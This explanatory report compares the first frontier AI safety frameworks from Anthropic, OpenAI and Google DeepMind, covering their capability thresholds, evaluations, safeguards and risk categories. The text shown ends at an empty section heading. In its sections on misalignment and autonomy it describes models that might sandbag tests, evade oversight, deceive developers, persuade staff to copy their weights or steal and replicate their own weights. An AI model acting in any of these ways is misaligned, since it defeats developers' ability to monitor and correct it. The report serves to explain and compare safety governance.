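# The first frontier AI safety frameworks compared: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023–2024

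## What were the first frontier safety frameworks, and how were they meant to work?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" means the most capable models at the time. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) wrote the first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, though no law required them to. The frameworks covered very large harms, which Anthropic (2023) put at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The companies dealt with more ordinary problems, such as biased answers, elsewhere.

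### Four texts in thirteen months

Anthropic's 22-page Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. By "scaling" Anthropic meant making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The company presented the policy as a public commitment but did not try to write all the rules at once, an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic arranged dangers and safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It defined the level of its existing models and the next one up, and promised to define each further level by the time its models reached the one before.

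OpenAI came next, publishing its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023. The document is 27 pages long, though some pages are nearly empty, and is labelled a "living document". OpenAI said it wrote the framework because the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far short of what was necessary. Much of the text therefore covers research and organisation. It gives a team the job of measuring and forecasting risks, an advisory group the job of weighing the evidence, and company leaders the final decision. OpenAI admitted that its estimates of where the danger levels lay were speculative.

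Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 1.0 (FSF 1.0), followed on 17 May 2024. At seven pages, it is the shortest of the texts, and it is also the most tentative. The company described it as exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025. The delay did not worry its staff, who thought the models of the time could not yet pose the risks it covered (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). But the delay meant that FSF 1.0 was at first a trial procedure, whereas Anthropic's policy was in effect from the date on its cover.

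Anthropic then replaced its own policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which runs to 18 pages plus a summary and took effect on 15 October 2024. This report calls the two versions RSP 2023 and RSP 2024, after the names in the policy's changelog. Anthropic wanted the new text to serve as an internal operating procedure, a prototype for other companies and, possibly, a source of ideas for regulators. RSP 2024 also uses "ASL-3" to mean only a set of safeguards, whereas in RSP 2023 the term could also mean a model dangerous enough to need them.

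Anthropic shared credit for the idea with the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and later became the nonprofit METR. Google DeepMind adopted the British government's term for much the same approach, "responsible capability scaling". In May 2024, a few days after Google DeepMind published FSF 1.0, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one.

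### Weights, tests and effective compute

An AI model of the kind these frameworks cover is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes enormous quantities of data. Anyone with a copy of the file and the necessary hardware can run the model. Deployment means putting the model to use. Anthropic included use by its own staff, while OpenAI defined deployment as release for "external impact".

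A powerful model poses risks even before its release, because someone could steal the weights or, more speculatively, the model could escape control while the company was using it internally. Releasing the model adds the risk that some people will use it to do harm. Every framework therefore has security safeguards, which protect the weights from theft, and deployment safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and training the model to refuse certain requests.

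Developers use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a smaller set of examples, to make a model helpful and to teach it what to refuse. Someone with the model's weights can use the same technique to remove those refusals. Anthropic judged in RSP 2023 that this would almost certainly cost less than 1% of what the original training had cost. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may therefore still hold the knowledge, and a test of the finished product would miss it. OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, with no safeguards. Google DeepMind's definition of a model's capabilities included whatever foreseeable fine-tuning, or extra software built around the model, could bring out. Trying to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation.

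A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test for one such ability. Some evaluations check whether the model can complete a task by itself. Anthropic listed five sample tasks in RSP 2023 to give warning that a model might be able to survive and copy itself without human help. One task was to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and release it on a small test network with almost no defences. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Other evaluations measure how much a model helps a person. OpenAI sketched an experiment in which trained biologists write instructions for developing a biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model. The difference in their success is the model's contribution.

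Effective compute helps a company to decide when to run such tests. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, and models tend to become more capable as it grows. Raw compute is a poor yardstick, though, when methods are improving too. Suppose that a new algorithm reaches the old performance with half the calculation. A model trained with that algorithm on the old budget then has twice the effective compute of its predecessor. Anthropic put this generally in RSP 2024: a K-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement in performance equal to that from multiplying the earlier model's training compute by K. It also gave a rough estimate of the pace between 2018 and 2024. Compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting, a factor of about 3:

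4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

By this measure, the leading models advanced about 35-fold each year. Google DeepMind defined effective compute similarly, as a single measure combining model size, quantity of data, algorithms and compute, and estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. OpenAI used the term without defining it. Anthropic still regarded how to measure it as an open research question in 2024, so "four times the effective compute" at one company may not mean the same increase at another.

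### The shared logic

The companies use different terms, but they all make the same conditional promise, which people in the field call an if-then commitment. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before going further.

Each company names the dangerous abilities in advance. Google DeepMind explained most clearly how it chose them. Its staff looked for the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a given field, and then for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. FSF 1.0 lists, for example, the ability to give a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat. OpenAI's beta framework and Anthropic's RSP 2024 set similar thresholds, at serious help for people with only basic training. Setting a threshold early makes it harder for a company to argue that an ability is harmless when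 a finished product is waiting for release, because it has already written down that the ability is dangerous. OpenAI also planned safety drills, ideally every year, partly to practise resisting "the pressures of our business or our culture".

Next, the company tests whether its models are approaching the dangerous level. Thorough tests take time, and a model keeps improving during training, so a test that triggered only at that level would give too little warning. Anthropic set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of concern. Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass while still some way from the threshold. OpenAI relied more on prediction. Under the beta version of its framework, a forecast that a model would reach a high level of risk was enough to start the preparations.

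After a warning, the company must strengthen its safeguards. Security has to be ready before the model crosses the threshold in training, because a dangerous model is worth stealing as soon as it exists. Deployment safeguards aren't needed until release. RSP 2023 and FSF 1.0 both set out this sequence explicitly, and OpenAI also wanted its security hardened by the time a model reached the high level.

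Each framework set out what the company would do if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to make them safe. OpenAI ruled out deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and ruled out developing it further if the remaining risk was above "high". Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. These commitments are not equally firm, but none of the companies intended a general halt. Anthropic wrote that its goal was to make the use of more capable models safe, not to prohibit them. The scheme is attractive to developers because they have to take expensive precautions only when a model requires them.

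The frameworks depend on tests of a model's abilities, and these tests are the weak point of the design. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the testers may not have found the way to draw it out. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was not yet possible to put a true upper bound on what such models can do. In response, RSP 2024 shifted the burden of proof. Under the old policy, a bad result on a prespecified test triggered the precautions. Under the new one, staff must make a positive case that the model is far enough below the threshold, and if they cannot, Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed it. This default is stricter on paper, but Anthropic's own chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy judge whether the case is good enough.

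The first versions were also unfinished in parts they depended on. Anthropic called its five sample tasks placeholders. OpenAI's scorecard, meant to record each model's risk levels, was a template with "X%" in place of results. Google DeepMind had not yet set the thresholds for its early warning evaluations or decided which strength of safeguard each dangerous capability required. FSF 1.0 was therefore fairly specific about which capabilities would trigger a response, but left most of the response undecided.

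The companies gave different names to what are roughly the same parts:

| Text | Threshold | Test | Security safeguards | Deployment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2023 (Anthropic) | AI Safety Level, with its dangerous capabilities | Warning sign evaluations | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
| Preparedness Framework (beta) (OpenAI) | Risk level, from Low to Critical, in a Tracked Risk Category | Evaluations, with results in a Scorecard | Asset protection; containment measures | Deployment mitigations |
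| FSF 1.0 (Google DeepMind) | Critical Capability Level (CCL) | Early warning evaluations | Security mitigations | Deployment mitigations |
| RSP 2024 (Anthropic) | Capability Threshold | Capability assessment | Security Standard | Deployment Standard |

As of early December 2026, the latest published versions are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

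## Which dangers did each framework cover, and which did it leave out?

Each company narrowed its framework by setting a minimum scale of harm and listing the fields in which it would look for harm on that scale.

### How much harm counted

RSP 2023 covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but only if a model causes it directly and it would not have happened without the model. The policy would not apply if AI gradually weakened the institutions that keep people safe and thousands died as a result. Anthropic called this kind of indirect harm important but put it outside the document's scope.

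OpenAI's beta framework used the same sum of money but gave no number of deaths, referring only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". It did not require the harm to be direct. It also explicitly included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Anthropic addressed similar risks less explicitly, noting that the worst catastrophes could far exceed its figures.

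Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 refers to "severe risks" but gives no figure, so readers have to infer the scale from examples such as cyberattacks that disrupt critical national infrastructure. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a glossary and distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm, but gives no figure for either.

The lack of a figure for catastrophic harm makes little difference to everyday testing, because staff test what models can do and don't estimate death tolls. It matters more when a company decides whether a danger belongs in its framework. Anthropic's RSP 2024 kept the word "catastrophic" but dropped the figures and offered no other definition. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework became more precise and set the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

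OpenAI now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. Its threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework keeps its own definitions.

### The lists of dangers

All the companies worried about biological weapons, but their lists of dangers otherwise differed, as the table shows. In these documents, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

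| Danger | RSP 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | FSF 1.0 | RSP 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Left to future work | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under assessment, with no threshold |
| Persuasion | No | Yes | No | No |
| Models that operate and copy themselves unaided | Yes | Yes, under model autonomy | Yes, as a form of misuse | As a checkpoint only |
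| Models that speed up AI research | Only in the sketch of ASL-4 | Yes, under model autonomy | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI had the longest list of dangers. It described its four Tracked Risk Categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" and said that any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine would have to set off at least one of them. It also admitted that the list was almost certainly incomplete, and assigned its Preparedness team to search for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised to revise their lists but set up no comparable search. The usefulness of OpenAI's search is hard to judge, because its sample scorecard has a row for unknown unknowns, marked "Low", but the company gave no scale for scoring them.

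Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the company said it already tested its models in those fields and might add them later. Until it added them, the framework set no threshold for those fields and so specified no response to a bad test result.

All three companies listed autonomy as a danger, but they did not always mean the same thing by it. Anthropic included a model acting against the wishes of its developers and users. Google DeepMind defined it as the misuse of models that can act over long periods and in many fields. OpenAI also began with misuse, but added that a model would need autonomy to steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources.

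AI research differs from the other dangers because speeding it up would cause harm only indirectly, through what the research produces. Google DeepMind included it because a model that speeds up AI development could help malicious people build dangerous systems. OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", in which a model improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon changes too fast for people to react. Anthropic added a research threshold in RSP 2024 for the related reason that progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. That threshold would have been hard to justify under a strict reading of the 2023 test of direct damage.

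### More dangerous than what?

In RSP 2023, Anthropic judged how much danger a model added by comparing it with search engines and textbooks, which also help people who want to build weapons. It allowed that a model might later need weaker safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but it refused to count information available from other companies' language models. It wrote that the catastrophic risk posed by rival models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

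Suppose five companies release models one after another, each slightly more useful to someone building a bioweapon than the last. Each model adds almost nothing compared with its predecessor, so none looks dangerous, but the fifth may add a great deal compared with a search engine. Anthropic's rule was meant to prevent this drift, which the company called a "race to the bottom".

RSP 2024 measured the danger from CBRN weapons against a fixed baseline. Anthropic would compare what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The fixed date keeps the standard from weakening as AI-written material spreads across the web. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and it did not say whether the chatbots already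 online in 2023 count as online resources.

OpenAI's beta framework has no single baseline. For CBRN threats, the baseline was textbooks and search engines, and for persuasion it was human writing. One cybersecurity measure was whether a model more than halved the time key tasks took. OpenAI did not mention rival models. FSF 1.0 is even vaguer, comparing the help a model gives an amateur with "other means", which Google DeepMind did not define. Both companies later chose baselines from before the spread of chatbots. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021 for biological and chemical threats, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework compares misuse risks with a world without generative AI.

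A serious argument against ignoring rivals is that expensive safeguards may prevent very little harm if an attacker can get the same help from another company's unprotected model. All three companies eventually made room for this argument. They leave rival models out when deciding whether a model is dangerous, but may consider them when deciding how much protection it needs. Anthropic wrote in RSP 2024 that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025, provided it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has no such condition. The company may treat an equally capable, less protected public model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. This brings back much of the drift that Anthropic's original rule was supposed to stop.

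### Models that act against their developers

Of the first three frameworks, RSP 2023 deals most directly with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic warned that because methods of steering AI are imperfect, an autonomous model could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse it. However, the framework's tests measured whether a model could survive and copy itself, not whether it was inclined to. Anthropic also thought that a model at ASL-3 would be unlikely to get past even simple security, so the containment measures at that level mainly guard against people stealing the model.

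Anthropic's stronger requirements appeared only in a sketch of ASL-4. At that level the company would have to make an "affirmative case", an argument backed by evidence, that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. Testers would have to consider whether a model was sabotaging the tests. If monitoring software caught an attempt to smuggle out weights or alter a training run, it would trigger a shutdown procedure. None of this was binding, and Anthropic expected the final rules for the higher levels to look little like its guesses.

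OpenAI did write a one-sentence rule. To protect against Critical risk, it required "dependable evidence" that a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. OpenAI did not explain what evidence would be dependable, and it required nothing similar at the High level. It placed tests for deception under persuasion, including a sample test in which a model would try to talk employees into copying its weights to a new location. The rule may be short because OpenAI divided the work. In its update for the UK AI Safety Summit, the company described a separate effort to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), to which it planned to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. It introduced the Preparedness team mainly as a response to misuse.

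In FSF 1.0, Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI under future work and noted that protection against systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require new tests and controls. Its autonomy threshold would still cover some misaligned models, because a model that can rent hardware and run copies of itself crosses the threshold whether or not it is misaligned. But the deployment safeguards in FSF 1.0 mostly limit what people can get out of a model, and would do little to restrain one that was acting on its own.

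RSP 2024 narrowed Anthropic's coverage of self-copying and made its coverage of AI research firmer. The company turned its self-copying threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts further testing but no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and now believed that the abilities it first described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It also moved the affirmative case out of the speculative sketch and attached it to the new threshold for AI research, but wrote only that it expected to require such a case, and put off the details until a model reached the checkpoint.

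The other two companies expanded their coverage in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added "deceptive alignment", which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The company took no position on how likely this was. At the lower of two levels, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would undermine human control. The company proposed using software to monitor the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, this monitoring is no longer enough, and the company did not yet have a remedy. Version 2.0 also removed the earlier autonomy domain.

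In April 2025, OpenAI split up its model autonomy category. It continued to track AI self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and self-copying into a new group of "Research Categories", which it would study without full thresholds. The group also includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI now planned for misaligned models separately from malicious users. It could argue, for example, that a misaligned model lacked the ability to act alone or that human and AI overseers would catch it.

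Some of these additions were weaker than others. In version 3.0, of September 2025, Google DeepMind called its section on misalignment "illustrative only" and set no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 added criteria, but only for the lower level, which the company now classes as a source of "significant" harm. The company no longer lists the higher level and instead addresses severe misalignment risk through its thresholds for AI research.

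### Cyberattacks and persuasion

Anthropic named cyberattacks as a catastrophic danger in 2023 but declined to set a threshold for them in 2024, saying that the right threshold and safeguards were unclear and that the abilities that help attackers might also help defenders. Instead, it promised to consult experts, consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber abilities, and test its models "either pre- or post-deployment". The uncertainty was real, but the last promise is weak for a framework meant to give early warning, since it allows Anthropic to release a model before finding out what the model can do in an attack.

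Persuasion has the most contested history of any category. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness work, listed "individualized persuasion" among four priority risks in a statement to the US Senate. Persuading people well normally takes skill and effort, but OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce persuasive material at almost no cost, limited only by its abilities. OpenAI's beta scale ran from a model that writes as persuasively as a low-quality article to one that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Anthropic considered the same danger in 2024 but left it out, saying that nobody yet understood it well enough.

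OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company would handle the risk through other rules, including limits on using its products for political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. It also said that persuasion did not fit its five new criteria for tracking a danger. These require the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm to be either immediate or impossible to repair.

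The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has a role in countering ordinary persuasion, but not that it could cope with a model at OpenAI's Critical level, or even at High. He also pointed out that a preparedness framework exists to track dangers long before they become problems. His objection to relying on society is strong, and OpenAI's earlier talk of controlling nation-states is hard to reconcile with the claim that persuasion falls short of severe harm. OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion had failed, but it has a better case on the last one, since beliefs often change slowly and can change back.

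Five months later Google DeepMind made the opposite choice, adding "harmful manipulation" in version 3.0. A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Google DeepMind also thought that such harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, but it used these points to argue against the most expensive security rather than to leave the danger out. Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it among the risks that the company must address to comply with the law. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no detailed risk levels for manipulation. It still thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

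## Did each framework rate the whole model or each danger separately?

In RSP 2023, Anthropic gave each model a single level, and one dangerous ability was enough to raise it. OpenAI scored a model separately in each of its four Tracked Risk Categories. Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 set seven thresholds that a model either reached or did not, with no scores or overall rating.

### One level, eight scores or seven thresholds

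Anthropic's lowest level, ASL-1, is for systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess. In 2023 Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought its rivals' leading models probably belonged there too. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but isn't yet much use to an attacker. For example, it might give information about bioweapons that a search engine wouldn't find, but too unreliably to help anyone.

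Anthropic classed a model as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed "early signs" of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A model counted even if it needed further fine-tuning or better tools to do these things, as long as the extra work cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The safeguards were cumulative, so an ASL-3 model also needed everything required at ASL-2.

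OpenAI defined four grades (Low, Medium, High and Critical) separately for each of its four categories. Staff were to score a model twice in every category, once without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and once with them (post-mitigation). The pre-mitigation scores determined how well the company had to guard the weights, and the post-mitigation scores determined whether it could release the model. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a model that can buy server space scores Medium for autonomy. With safeguards, it fails the task and its score drops to Low.

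Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 sets seven Critical Capability Levels, one for autonomy and two each for biology, cyberattacks and AI research. They don't form a scale. In biology, one level covers helping an amateur develop a known threat, and the other covers helping an expert develop a new one. In cybersecurity, one covers attacks that a model carries out alone, and the other covers attacks that it helps an amateur carry out. Only AI research has a level 2. The other thresholds are all "level 1", which leaves room for higher levels later.

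### Similar names at different heights

The table shortens the wording of the main thresholds. For OpenAI it gives the two grades that restrict what the company may do.

| Danger | RSP 2023: ASL-3 | Preparedness Framework (beta): High | Preparedness Framework (beta): Critical | FSF 1.0: CCLs | RSP 2024: Capability Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | Enables anyone with basic training to create a threat, or an expert to develop a new one | Enables anyone to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one; or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment | Significantly helps a non-expert to develop known threats; separately, significantly helps an expert to develop new, severe ones | Significantly helps people with a basic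 technical background to obtain, produce or deploy weapons |
| Cyberattack | Same general wording as for biological weapons | Unaided, develops high-value attacks on well-defended targets, or carries out a detailed attack plan | Unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations; separately, enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks | None |
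| Replication | Passes half of a set of simpler tasks | None | Survives and copies itself profitably with minimal instruction, or steals its own weights | Acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware | None, only a checkpoint |
| AI research | None | Completes open-ended tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Does AI research with full autonomy | Greatly speeds up research, for example tripling the pace of algorithmic progress; at level 2, could automate all of it cheaply | Does all the work of an entry-level researcher, or doubles the usual pace of progress |

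The gap is widest for replication. Anthropic counted a model as showing "early signs" if it passed half of a small set of tasks. These included adding a feature to Flask, a widely used web programming tool, and fine-tuning a small public model to insult anyone who asked its birthday. The testers supplied a funded account for tasks that needed cloud computing, and nobody tried to stop the model. Anthropic did not expect a model at this level to survive for long in the real world.

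OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's tasks is its Medium score. A model scores Medium if it can reliably rent a server and complete a freelance job, or if it can handle well-specified coding tasks on a toy project. Anthropic's tasks are perhaps slightly harder, since they involve Flask, a real piece of software, but they are far easier than what OpenAI requires for Critical. A model scores Critical if it can make enough money to keep itself running and copy itself with minimal instruction, or if it can get its own weights past existing security. Critical is closer to Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4, a model that could survive in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

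Google DeepMind's "autonomy level 1" sits near the top of OpenAI's scale, despite its low number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, matched it to OpenAI's Critical level and called it "a five alarm fire". He placed Google DeepMind's "level 1" threshold for automated cyberattacks between OpenAI's Medium and High. People with limited expertise can already carry out such attacks, and Google DeepMind was worried mainly about how cheap and numerous they would become.

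OpenAI's scale also has a gap for cyberattacks. Its High and Critical grades both describe a model that does the work itself. A model that coached an amateur through an attack on a power grid would reach Google DeepMind's second cyber threshold, but might score only Medium as OpenAI worded its grades. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz imagined a similar case, a GPT-5 that let many more people carry out valuable attacks, but only with repeated human help. He thought it was unclear whether releasing it would be responsible, but OpenAI's rules would have allowed it.

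The biological thresholds are closer together. They all depend partly on how little training a person needs before the model can make up the difference, though the companies set that level differently. OpenAI's High grade mentions an introductory undergraduate biology course. Google DeepMind wrote only "non-expert". If that means a biology student, its threshold is close to OpenAI's High, but if it means anybody, the threshold is closer to OpenAI's Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the distinction mattered much, because he thought a few billion people could get through the relevant introductory material in six months with a digital textbook and GPT-4.

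Small differences in wording can also change which models meet a threshold. The main text of RSP 2024 refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons, while the full definition in its appendix uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helped only with production would meet the appendix's definition but might not meet the main text's. Anthropic presented the appendix as the complete version, so the broader wording presumably applies.

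### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company has trained a model that gives someone with basic biology training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The model is poor at cyberattacks and can't do much without supervision.

Under RSP 2023 this is probably an ASL-3 model. Anthropic had not yet settled how much extra help counts as a "substantial" increase in risk, but enabling people with so little training is the kind of change it had in mind. The whole model then needs ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards, and Anthropic must define ASL-4 before it trains the model further. Some of these requirements have little to do with biology. Before release, outside experts would have to try to misuse the model for cyberattacks as well as weapons, even though earlier tests had found it weak at cyberattacks. Anthropic would also have to monitor internal use of the model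 for unexpected attempts to act in the real world.

OpenAI would score the same model High for CBRN before mitigation and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. One High score requires stronger security and blocks release, but development can continue because only a Critical score restricts it. To release the model, OpenAI has to bring only the CBRN score down to Medium, for example by removing material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, or giving access only to trusted users. These safeguards have to stop the student but not necessarily a professor, because a model at Medium may still give meaningful help to experts. OpenAI considered that risk limited because such people already have expertise and a reputation.

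Google DeepMind would find that the model had reached one threshold, "bio amateur enablement level 1", and none of the other six. FSF 1.0 doesn't specify which safeguards that threshold requires. As Mowshowitz put it, "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans." The company would write a response plan, choosing from its five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards. If suitable safeguards weren't ready, it could put the model on hold or run more precise tests.

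The results differ much more if the abilities are reversed. A model that knows little biology but passes half of Anthropic's autonomy tasks is still ASL-3 under RSP 2023, with the same safeguards as before, including having experts try to get its help with weapons. OpenAI would probably score it Medium, which restricts nothing, and it would fall well short of Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold.

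ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, was a real model much like the first example. It had a High rating for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), but in December 2025 the company was still preparing for its models to reach High in cybersecurity. Their scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

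### Broad safeguards or targeted ones

A single level is easy to understand and hard to evade. A model at ASL-3 needs all the safeguards for that level, so staff don't have to decide which ones belong to which danger. This also offers some protection against testing mistakes. If testers find that a model is dangerous in biology but miss its hacking ability, the full set of safeguards still covers both.

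The argument is strongest for security. A thief who copies the weights gets all of a model's abilities at once, so a company can't protect only the dangerous ones. OpenAI's beta framework reflected this, because a High score in any category was enough to require stronger security. OpenAI still meant to adapt the protection to the likely thieves, and gave the example of foreign disinformation groups for a model that scored High for persuasion. The choice between one rating and several matters much more for safeguards on use, because a filter for questions about pathogens costs less and annoys fewer people than restrictions on everything.

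OpenAI gave three reasons for its separate categories. Fine-tuning a model for one field may bring out abilities that general testing misses, specialists can design better tests for their own subjects, and targeted safeguards reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". Only the third reason supports separate ratings. The first two justify testing each danger separately, which Anthropic could also do while giving the model a single level. OpenAI also noted that abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate, which its experience with ChatGPT Agent confirmed, and it therefore let any one category trigger its rules.

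Separate ratings can miss dangers that arise in combination. OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact and said it had grouped the risks partly for operational convenience. But the beta framework has no rule for a model that falls just short of High in both cybersecurity and autonomy. Such a model would get two Medium scores, though being able to both hack and act alone fairly well may make it more dangerous than either score suggests. In 2025 OpenAI described a version of this problem, warning that a model with strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might get past the company's monitoring and so weaken its control over every other risk.

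Targeted safeguards can also be too narrow. In OpenAI's sample scorecard, safeguards lower a model's persuasion rating from Medium to Low, based largely on tests of political persuasion. Mowshowitz objected that merely teaching the model to refuse political requests would not remove the important danger. He suggested testing it on harmless persuasion, such as getting people to drink more water, because a model that is good at that could also persuade them to do something harmful.

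Google DeepMind bases each threshold on an analysis of how a model could cause harm in one field, so it never has to decide whether a given level in cybersecurity is as bad as the same level in biology. The drawback is that readers can tell very little from a threshold's number about how serious it is. Level 1 in machine learning research means speeding up work at a leading laboratory, which many companies would welcome, while level 1 in cyber enablement means enabling an amateur to attack critical infrastructure. Until the company decided which safeguards went with which threshold, readers had no other way to tell how seriously it took each one.

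### Did a Medium score matter?

OpenAI's rules on security, release and further development all begin at High or Critical. Medium appears in them only as the highest post-mitigation score at which OpenAI may release a model. The boundary between Medium and High therefore matters, but the boundary between Low and Medium has no effect on what the company may do. In the sample scorecard, OpenAI reduces two scores from Medium to Low, although the framework didn't require it to.

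OpenAI included the lower grades because it believed that following gradual changes would help it "get in front of escalating threats", and its staff had to prepare monthly reports and forecasts. A rise from Low to Medium could be a useful warning even if it triggered no rule. But the framework contained no instructions for responding, so the warning's usefulness depended on people acting on it.

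The width of the Medium band was a more serious problem. Under OpenAI's definitions, a model that doubled the speed of some hacking tasks and a model that could almost attack well-defended targets alone could both be Medium. Mowshowitz was mostly comfortable with releasing a model that had just reached Medium, but not one that had almost reached High. He wanted numerical scores, so that a company could rate a model 2.6 on the persuasion scale, for instance. He also thought that High and Critical were too close together. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can either develop valuable exploits or carry out a detailed plan. He argued that a model that could do both would be almost at Critical.

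Anthropic's lower levels had more practical effect than OpenAI's. Like OpenAI's Low, ASL-1 required nothing, but ASL-2 came with duties that already applied to Claude 2. Anthropic had to publish a description of each significant new model, enforce rules on its use and protect the weights against opportunistic thieves. OpenAI did many similar things whatever the model's score, as part of its general safety work.

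### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their systems

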